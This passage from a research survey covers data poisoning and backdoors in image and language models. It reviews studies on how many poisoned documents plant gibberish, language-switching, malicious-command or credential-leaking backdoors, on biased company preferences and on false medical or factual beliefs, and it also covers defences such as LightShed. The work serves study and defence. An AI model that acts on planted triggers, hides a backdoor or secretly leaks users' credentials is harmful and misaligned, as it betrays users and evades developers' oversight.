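The last row shows no real damage, because the automatic classifier also marked up to 8% of the clean models' pictures as wrong. The damage to the next 18 concepts means that the model did not treat "dog" as a separate attribute, contrary to the mixture formula's assumption. A user therefore can't avoid the attack by asking for a hound. The wider damage also makes it hard for an attacker to change only one concept, and makes the attack easier to notice.

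The researchers also combined attacks on many concepts. When they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL produced poor pictures even for concepts that nobody had attacked. These attacks used 25,000 poisoned images in total, a fifth of the training data if the update had 100,000 clean pairs. The model trained from scratch needed about 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage, which is 50,000 images, or nearly 5% of its data. In both cases, general damage took at least a few percent of the whole dataset, as one would expect.

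### Detecting and removing image poison

Plain mislabelling is easy to catch. Developers of image models often use software that scores how well each caption fits its picture. Shan and colleagues found that such a filter caught 89% of mislabelled images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. At the same false-positive rate, it caught only 47% of Nightshade images, and removing those lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing every caption with an automatically generated one lowered it by less than 6 points.

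Those tests covered the defences that the tool's own developers tried in 2023. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later defence, LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues designed to find and remove this kind of alteration. LightShed relies on the added patterns being more regular than a picture's natural detail. Its neural network suppresses the picture's content and reconstructs only the added pattern. If a measure of that pattern's randomness crosses a threshold, LightShed flags the image and subtracts the pattern from it. The method accurately reconstructs patterns from several protection tools, including patterns like Nightshade's, and still works after moderate editing of the image.

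Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would help artists even if developers learned to detect it, because developers would then leave the marked pictures out of their training data. LightShed weakens that argument, since a developer who can remove Nightshade's pattern can still train on the picture.

These defences do not carry over directly to text, because a web page with a false claim about a kettle has no added pattern to subtract.

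### The lethal dose conjecture

The experiments suggest that rare subjects are easy to poison because a model sees few clean examples of them. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a similar idea for classifiers in general. They conjectured that if even the most efficient learning method needs at least s clean examples, drawn at random, to classify a particular input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/s poisoned examples in a training set of N.

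The intuition comes from sampling. Suppose s examples are just enough to learn from. If N/s of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of s examples contains one poisoned example on average, so it is likely to contain at least one.

Under the conjecture, the tolerable dose again depends on the amount of competing clean data. The example corpus has about 8.9 billion documents of 1,680 tokens. If 10,000 of them concern the kettle, a method that draws documents at random must draw about 890,000 to find one. If one is enough to learn the fact, s is about 890,000 and N/s is 10,000, the number of honest documents about the kettle. If the method needs several such documents, s is larger and the tolerable dose is smaller.

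Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three simplified tasks:

- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find the right label for each of k groups. It needs on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training set defeats any defence.
- The inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise a label for each one. With M inputs, it needs on the order of M examples and fails when about 1/M of the set is poisoned.
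- Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The closer an input lies to the boundary between two clouds, the more examples the learner needs and the less poison it can tolerate.

The proofs cover only learners that depend on the training data, not ones that know the answer in advance. For all other tasks, including language modelling, the claim remains a conjecture. Even where it holds, it gives only an order of magnitude, because "about N/s" leaves out a constant factor. It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete clean examples, whereas someone who publishes web pages can usually only add to the corpus.

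A known defence comes close to the conjectured limit. It splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Since one added document lands in only one part, it can change only one vote. If 250 models all agree, an attacker has to corrupt about half of them to change the result. The more efficiently the models learn, the smaller each part can be and the more votes the defender gets. Wang and colleagues made the models more efficient by training them on altered copies of the training images. This doubled the amount of poison the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with about the same accuracy.

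This defence would greatly reduce the quality of a large language model, because splitting the example corpus into 250 parts would leave each model with only 60 billion tokens. Developers instead train one model on everything, so the limit for the best possible defence is a poor guide to how much poison an ordinary model withstands. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, larger models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones.

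The conjecture also considers only one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate how well attacks work on many inputs at once, because poison that works on one input may not affect another. Repeating a small attack for every subject would again require a lot of poison.

### A bound from collective action

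Competing clean data also determines the result in a theory of how people can coordinate changes to their own data to influence a company's model (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*). For example, freelancers might all add the same unusual formatting (the signal) to their résumés so that the model learns to associate it with a certain job category (the target label).

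The main bound is easy to derive for an ideal classifier that always picks the most common label for each input. Suppose the group contributes m examples with the signal and the target label, and n honest examples already carry the signal. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, be the largest lead that any other label has over the target label among honest examples of the same input, as a fraction of those examples.

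The target label wins on any input where the group's examples outnumber Δ times the honest ones. The inputs where it loses can therefore contain at most Δn of the group's m examples. If the inputs on which the group later uses the signal resemble those it contributed, its success rate S satisfies

S ≥ 1 − Δn/m.

In the published form, the last term is a product of three factors: how common the signal is among honest examples, how strongly those examples favour another label, and the ratio of honest to coordinated data in the whole training set. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), which extends the theory to several groups, calls them rarity, difficulty and mass. Multiplying the first and third gives n/m, and the size of the training set cancels out.

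With n = 10,000 and the least favourable value, Δ = 1, the bound gives no guarantee for 10,000 coordinated examples, but it guarantees at least 50% success for 20,000 and at least 90% for 100,000. If the honest data only slightly favour another label, with Δ = 0.2, then 20,000 examples are enough to guarantee 90%. Actual success can be higher, because the bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of the honest examples.

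This theorem applies to a classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly, and nobody has proved the same for a language model that writes free text. Hardt and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that very small groups can have significant control over a platform's model. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on the research, *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, experiments with language models on freelancers' résumés confirmed the predictions.

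When several groups act at once, they can interfere with each other if their signals overlap and their goals differ. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees that each group can calculate even if it knows nothing about the others' plans.

Planning is harder for an attacker on the open web, because both the bound and the share within the attribute depend on n, which the attacker usually doesn't know. Someone who plants 10,000 documents expecting 10,000 honest ones will have a 50% share if the guess is right, but only 17% if the corpus holds 50,000 honest ones.

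The attacker can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a signal that no honest document contains. Then n is zero, and the bound guarantees complete success with a single example. This guarantee holds only for the ideal classifier, since a real model may need many examples before it learns anything from them.

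## Trigger phrases and the near-constant number of documents

A backdoor with a made-up trigger is the narrowest target an attacker can choose. No clean document contains the trigger, so every document that does is poisoned, however much clean text the corpus holds. The attacker is then limited mainly by how many examples the model needs to learn what should follow the trigger.

### Why the size of the corpus can drop out

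A linear classifier shows how this works. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the sign of the total. Suppose the trigger is a feature of size r that appears in m identical poisoned examples and in no clean ones, and that the poisoned examples contain nothing else. Training chooses the trigger's weight w to minimise

½w² + Cm · max(0, 1 − rw).

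The first term keeps the weight small. The second penalises the classifier until it gives the attacker's label with a margin of 1, and the constant C sets how much each example counts. Clean examples add nothing to either term because they don't contain the trigger. The best weight is Cmr until the poisoned examples reach the margin, and 1/r after that. The classifier has therefore fully learned the backdoor once

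m ≥ 1 / (Cr²).

This formula does not include the number of clean examples. A weaker trigger requires more copies, and a strong enough trigger requires only one.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one example can be enough under more realistic conditions, including in neural networks with several layers. Their attacker cannot see the clean data but knows how much there is and how the developer trains the model. The clean examples may also overlap slightly with the poisoned one. If there are n clean examples, none larger than R, and τ limits the overlap (0 for none, 1 for complete), the proof for linear classifiers requires a poisoned example of size

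r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

With no overlap, this reduces to 1/√C, which agrees with the simpler formula for m = 1. With some overlap and a large training set, it approaches nτR, so the required strength grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. In practice, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on standard datasets, using much weaker examples than the proof requires.

An attacker who writes web pages can't make a phrase thousands of times stronger than ordinary text, so they have to rely on repetition instead. The proofs don't show how many repetitions it takes to poison a language model.

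*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that a classifier can be backdoored only if it can memorise something irrelevant in addition to learning the correct rule. According to Peinemann and colleagues' summary of the paper, the number of poisoned examples needed for one family of linear classifiers depends on the number of features and the permitted error, but not on the size of the training set. With 1,000 features and a permitted error of 1%, that number is on the order of 100,000. The number can therefore be constant and still large, and only experiments can show how large it is for language models.

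### The experiment with 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They trained every version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

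The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only become measurable after further training for the task.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the two sets of output by perplexity, which is high for gibberish because random tokens are hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since text is noticeably degraded at that point.

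The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The table shows the Chinchilla-optimal runs with 250 documents, using approximate values from the charts Anthropic published with the research.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Progress through training when perplexity began to rise | Increase at the end |
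|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model trained on 22 times as much data as the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a share 22 times smaller. The attack still worked at least as well. If it had required the same share at both sizes, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

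Doubling the poison to 500 documents mainly made the backdoor appear earlier. In models of all four sizes, perplexity began to climb steeply about a quarter of the way through training, when the models had processed about 125 poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the steep climb began in the three larger models after roughly 110 to 150. The number of poisoned documents processed is therefore a much better guide to when the backdoor appears than the share of training completed.

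Souly and colleagues tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this behaviour could be anywhere in that range, including just above 100.

### Separating the corpus from the model

In the main comparison, larger models also had larger corpora. A larger corpus might dilute the poison while a larger model learns from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs on half and double the usual data help to separate these effects by changing the amount of clean text but not the model. For the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity rose after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it rose after about 100 to 200, again with no clear effect of corpus size. These runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data.

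The researchers then tried a different behaviour on Pythia 6.9B, an existing model whose developers have published copies saved at many stages of its training. They took the copy from halfway through and trained it further on data designed to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. This differs from producing gibberish because the model has to continue sensibly in German.

The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of training examples in runs of 300 batches. Each batch was a group of 1,024 examples that the training algorithm processed before adjusting the model's parameters, so the full runs contained between about 300 and 15,000 poisoned examples. Models that had processed the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, even though a model at the lowest rate had processed about 50 times as much data to reach that number as a model at the highest rate.

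The amount of clean training before the attack made little difference either. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each at the same learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each adjustment) on batches that contained only poison. All three usually switched to German after four of these batches.

A poisoned copy scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests of language and reasoning.

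### Why densely poisoned batches need more poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether the way poisoned examples are grouped matters, or only their number. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect, but the attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

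One hypothesis is that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments towards the planted behaviour. A batch with 512 poisoned examples produces only one adjustment, averaged over all the examples in the batch. The same 512 examples spread across 512 batches produce 512 adjustments, each building on the last. The experiments were not designed to prove this hypothesis.

The other results are compatible with this explanation. Changing Pythia's language with batches that contained only poison took about 4,100 examples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough when scattered through pretraining, though the comparison is loose because the behaviours and models differed. The all-poison batches also needed only four adjustments, so the required number of adjustments must depend on how strongly each one pushes the model.

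*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In one set of runs with 1,500 poisoned examples, the rate of unwanted behaviour peaked at between 42% and 62% in each run, however many clean examples the researchers added. The largest dataset had 400,000 clean examples, so a batch of 128 contained an average of 0.48 poisoned ones.

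In web-scale pretraining, poison is almost always spread thinly. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the example corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, so two would seldom fall in the same batch.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can test a wider range of dataset sizes. According to Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that 100 poisoned examples were enough during fine-tuning to make the language model T5 treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. But that experiment did not test how the result changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

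Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Some clean data might still hinder the attacker. To compete with the poison, a clean example would have to show the model refusing a harmful request that includes the trigger. The dataset had one harmful request followed by a refusal for every poisoned example, but those requests lacked the trigger. The rest of the clean data consisted of ordinary instructions, which are even less related to the backdoor. The experiment shows that a large amount of unrelated data gives little protection, but it didn't test how well contradicting data would work.

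The result was similar for a backdoor that switched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from English to German. The attack took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results. If n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples, the success rate S is approximately

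S = (2/n)^(bᵐ),

with b about 0.9. Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

m = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ) / ln(1/b).

Dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has little influence. For an 80% success rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises m by only 17%, whatever the value of b. This is why Souly and colleagues call the number "near-constant" rather than constant. The formula predicts the number itself poorly, since b = 0.9 gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples instead of the 50 to 90 in the experiments. The gap may come from rounding b. They also warn that other formulas could fit the same data. Their formula for Pythia does not depend on dataset size.

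Other settings matter much more. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Attacks on Llama also depended on the order of the data, and worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the end, 100 or more could still work, but not if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only with respect to the amount of clean data, and may change with other training settings.

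### Do larger models need fewer examples?

Souly and colleagues also hypothesize that larger models can resist dilution because they learn more from each example. If a larger corpus weakens the poison a little and a larger model learns a little faster, the two effects could leave the required number of poisoned documents roughly unchanged. An earlier paper gives this some support. According to Souly and colleagues, *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning.

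The 72 models provide only weak evidence for this hypothesis. With 250 documents, the smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor and produced the least severe gibberish, but the 2-billion-parameter model was the fastest. With 500 documents, all four sizes learned it at about the same time. The hypothesis also assumes that larger models overcome some dilution, but the runs with half and double the data showed little sign of dilution.

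*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests the effect of model size more directly, because all three models in its main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) issue a malicious command. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 52% in the 1.7-billion model and 93% in the 4-billion model. The researchers measured these rates after post-training, so larger models may be better at learning the backdoor, better at retaining it, or both.

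### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues trained the 72 models on corpora that span a 43-fold range of sizes. The example corpus is 58 times as large as the largest of these, and the training data of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 127 times as large, so applying the result to either means assuming that it still holds at that size. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, also says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

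The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned also had less training per parameter than the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which had more than 110 tokens per parameter. The models they trained from scratch had at most 40, and those with 7 or 13 billion parameters had only 20. The most fully trained copy of Pythia 6.9B that they poisoned had already processed about 43, but they added the poison in a few batches at the end instead of spreading it through the training.

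Longer training could matter because clean data may gradually erase what the model learned from earlier poison. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor slowly weaken during further clean training. A simple calculation shows what this could do to the near-constant number. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the backdoor by one unit, and clean training shrinks the total by a factor of e (about 2.7) every T tokens. If m documents are spread evenly through a corpus of N tokens, the strength at the end is

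s = (mT/N) · (1 − e^(−N/T)).

When the corpus is much smaller than T, this is close to m, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. When the corpus is much larger than T, it is close to mT/N, which is proportional to the poison rate. A backdoor could therefore require a fixed number of poisoned documents in every corpus tested so far, but a fixed percentage of a much larger one.

Nobody has measured T for web-scale pretraining, and real backdoors may not fade in this way. The Pythia backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, which is slower than the calculation assumes. In experiments up to 260 billion tokens, the number of poisoned documents needed shows no sign of becoming a fixed percentage of the corpus, but that could still happen by 15 trillion.

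### More complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish is probably one of the easiest things to teach a model. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, but two papers from 2026 suggest it does.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 250 poisoned documents produced no malicious commands in any of five runs on models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows results for a trigger made of a rare string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. It gives the percentage of prompts for which the post-trained model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

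| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The last row averages three runs per model, all on 100 billion tokens. The other rows are single runs on corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, in order of model size.

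These results vary too much between runs to show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with 50,000 documents than in any of its three runs with ten times as many, even though those runs also had a higher poison rate. Chance is the most likely explanation.

The comparison with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues is also imperfect. The documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in theirs, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as 250 of theirs. Souly and colleagues also measured gibberish straight after pretraining, whereas the agent backdoor had to survive several more stages of training before anyone could measure it properly. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from post-training rather than from the complexity of the behaviour.

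A trigger's rarity doesn't guarantee success either. The same 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 93% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could appear in an ordinary request, and on 10.5% when it was the rare string. The test prompts differed, which may explain much of the gap. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a command from the internet might seem natural. The rare string accompanied unrelated tasks, for which the model had many clean examples of what to do instead. So clean data can compete with the planted behaviour even when it never contains the trigger.

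*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data more carefully, but it studied an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then publishes it. The fine-tuned agent does the task it was given but, from a chosen year onwards, also secretly sends the user's passwords or other credentials to the attacker. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the paper varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

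They counted a run as successful if the agent leaked credentials on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold and the required number was much higher than in their fine-tuning experiments.

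Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who plants just enough poison to succeed on average could easily fail against the one model that a developer trains.

Clean data also helped the attacker by teaching the model when to behave normally. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful runs leaked credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, and the more frequent leaks would make the backdoor much easier to discover. An attacker who poisons web pages doesn't have to supply the clean examples, because almost all the other documents in the corpus lack the trigger.

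## Changing what a model says about real subjects

Ordinary questions about a real company or medicine contain no trigger, so the poisoned share of the training text about that subject should predict how a poisoned model answers them. But papers on poisoning language models rarely report how much honest text about the subject the corpus contains. They usually give the poison rate in the whole corpus, or just the number of planted documents.

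### Favouring one company over its rival

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tried to make language models favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of rivals, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the chosen company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these directly into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

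The researchers trained five models from scratch, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 40 tokens of filtered web text per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then compared the probability each model gave to held-out answers with the probability it gave to the same answers with the company names swapped. A model's score is how often it gave the higher probability to the version favoring the attacker's company. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from a model that favors neither company.

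The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size. The poison in these runs was written as a chat between a user and an assistant. The last three columns give the difference after instruction tuning, which used no poisoned data.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.01%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
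|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the lowest poisoning rate shifted every model. But at the highest rate, the largest model preferred the attacker's company only 71.5% of the time, and raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% added just 0.3 percentage points.

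Repetition may explain why the effect levels off. At roughly 50 tokens each, the 40 planted texts total about 2,000 tokens, so at the highest rate the largest model trained on each text about 26,000 times. Once a model has memorised a text, further copies probably do little to change its answers about reasons the text doesn't mention.

A higher score also may not change the model's answers enough for a user to notice. A model could give slightly more probability to praise of Boeing than to praise of Airbus and still describe both companies' aircraft as safe.

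### Comparing equal amounts of poison

At a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift almost quadrupled between the smallest model and the largest. The simple mixture formula predicts the same shift in every model if unpoisoned text about Boeing and Airbus grows in proportion to the corpus, because a fixed poison rate then gives the attacker the same share of text about the two companies at every corpus size.

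The larger models trained on more text, so the same poisoning rate gave them more poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned tokens is the rate times 40 times the number of parameters. The next table orders the results before tuning by that number. The token counts are calculated from the published results, and Graf and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift in points |
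|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2.6 million to 52 million | all five sizes | 0.01% or 0.1% | 17.6 to 20.7 |

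The effect of a given amount of poison seems not to depend on corpus size in one comparison, but it may in another. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709-million model by 11.1, although the larger model's corpus was 11 times as big. In the second comparison, 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion model, whose corpus was nearly nine times as big, by only 11.2. The extra clean text may have weakened the poison.

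The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens more closely than the rate, but this is weak evidence that the number matters more. The larger models trained on larger corpora, so faster learning in those models could have hidden some dilution. Each figure averages only three pairs of companies, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The effect levels off above 2.6 million tokens, so runs above that level can't show whether the number or the rate matters. It is also unclear how many honest comparisons of Boeing and Airbus the models trained on.

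### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning on chat and safety examples removed most of the effect in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, shifts of 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6, leaving about a fifth of the shift at the two lower poison rates. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

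Those remaining shifts are hard to distinguish from noise. The test had 20 answers for each of three pairs of companies, so a shift of two or three points is one or two answers out of 60. The clean models' scores also varied after tuning, from 51.3% to 56.5%.

Graf and colleagues also tried two less conspicuous formats at the 0.1% rate, one with the labels "Q" and "A" and one with no labels. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the chat, question-and-answer and unlabelled formats caused shifts of 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points before tuning, and 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points afterwards. In the 65-million-parameter model, however, the unlabelled format had the largest effect after tuning, at 9.0 points.

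Part of the drop may be due to a difference in test format. The researchers tested each untuned model in the same format as its poison, but all the tuned models in a chat format. A model that had learned the preference mainly for unlabelled text could therefore seem to have lost it.

Instruction tuning doesn't remove every kind of poison. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for instance, still produced malicious commands after post-training. But a preference with no trigger seems much easier to remove, at least in models of this size.

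### False medical answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues measured harmful answers, instead of preferences, in models trained on poisoned data. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training dataset, by replacing some of its text with AI-written medical misinformation. The 60 medical topics they considered appear in the dataset well over 200,000 times each on average, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. Alber, Yang and colleagues used false claims about vaccines to find out how little poison would still have an effect.

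When poison made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information. At 0.001%, more than 7% of answers were harmful. Some of these errors would have occurred anyway, since unpoisoned medical models also make mistakes. Carew, in a summary for the medical digest JournalFeed, puts the increase over an unpoisoned model at about 5% for the lower rate, with a P value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence from a single training dataset.

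The poison made up only 0.001% of the training data, but all of it concerned one subject. The Pile holds about 800 gigabytes of text, or roughly 200 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 2 million tokens. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, or 500 tokens per article. At that length, 2 million tokens would make 4,000 articles, about 2% of the 200,000 mentions of an average topic. The real share could be quite different, since vaccines may be more or less common than the average topic and one article can mention them many times. Still, an increase of about 5% is not far from what the mixture formula would predict.

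The Llama 2 estimate assumes that the necessary poison rate stays the same in a larger corpus. If so, the example corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 300,000 articles. The assumption is reasonable if unpoisoned text about vaccines grows in proportion to the corpus, but the estimate may be too high if the number of poisoned articles matters more than their share.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. One would expect this from a narrow attack, because few questions on a broad test concern the false claims. The researchers therefore built a tool that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, where part of the team works. That figure doesn't show how many correct answers the tool would wrongly flag.

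### How many documents it takes to implant a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a model accept a single false claim, aiming to control models' factual beliefs for safety purposes. They define "belief" as behaviour they can test, such as whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and sticks to it when challenged.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary web pages and documents that treated false claims as true. Another model had written up to 40,000 of these documents for each of 24 claims, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens.

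The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to answer in line with the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge required more documents.

One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one test was to write code for a smart oven. Models generally applied plausible false claims in tasks like this and often defended them through four rounds of debate with another model. They were less consistent with absurd claims. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it.

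The best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false claim, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Documents that cited well-known institutions worked about as well as ones that cited invented institutions or none.

More varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but they helped it apply the claim to indirectly related questions. For plausible claims, repeated training on a smaller set worked about as well as a single pass through 40,000 documents. For one absurd claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents while keeping the total amount of training the same lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

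These conditions favoured the attacker. Half the documents in the main runs supported the false claim, and the model trained on them last. By then it was no longer training on the honest recipes from which it had learned that cakes bake at 350°F. In pretraining, honest and false documents would be mixed throughout. In the example corpus, 10,000 documents of 500 tokens would make up about 0.00003% of the tokens, and these experiments don't show what effect they would have at that dilution.

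False claims about events after a model's training data ends have an advantage, because no earlier text contradicts them. The researchers trained a detector to tell planted falsehoods from true statements using the internal activity of a smaller Llama model. It caught most of the less plausible falsehoods but missed all the false claims about these later events.

A belief implanted by training is also harder to dislodge than one supplied in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a model repeat a false claim, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a separate model on 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts. Those models withstood repeated pushback better than a model trained to accept false facts from its prompt. This matters for chatbots that search the web, because the pages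 they find become part of the prompt.

### The Pravda network's attempt at volume

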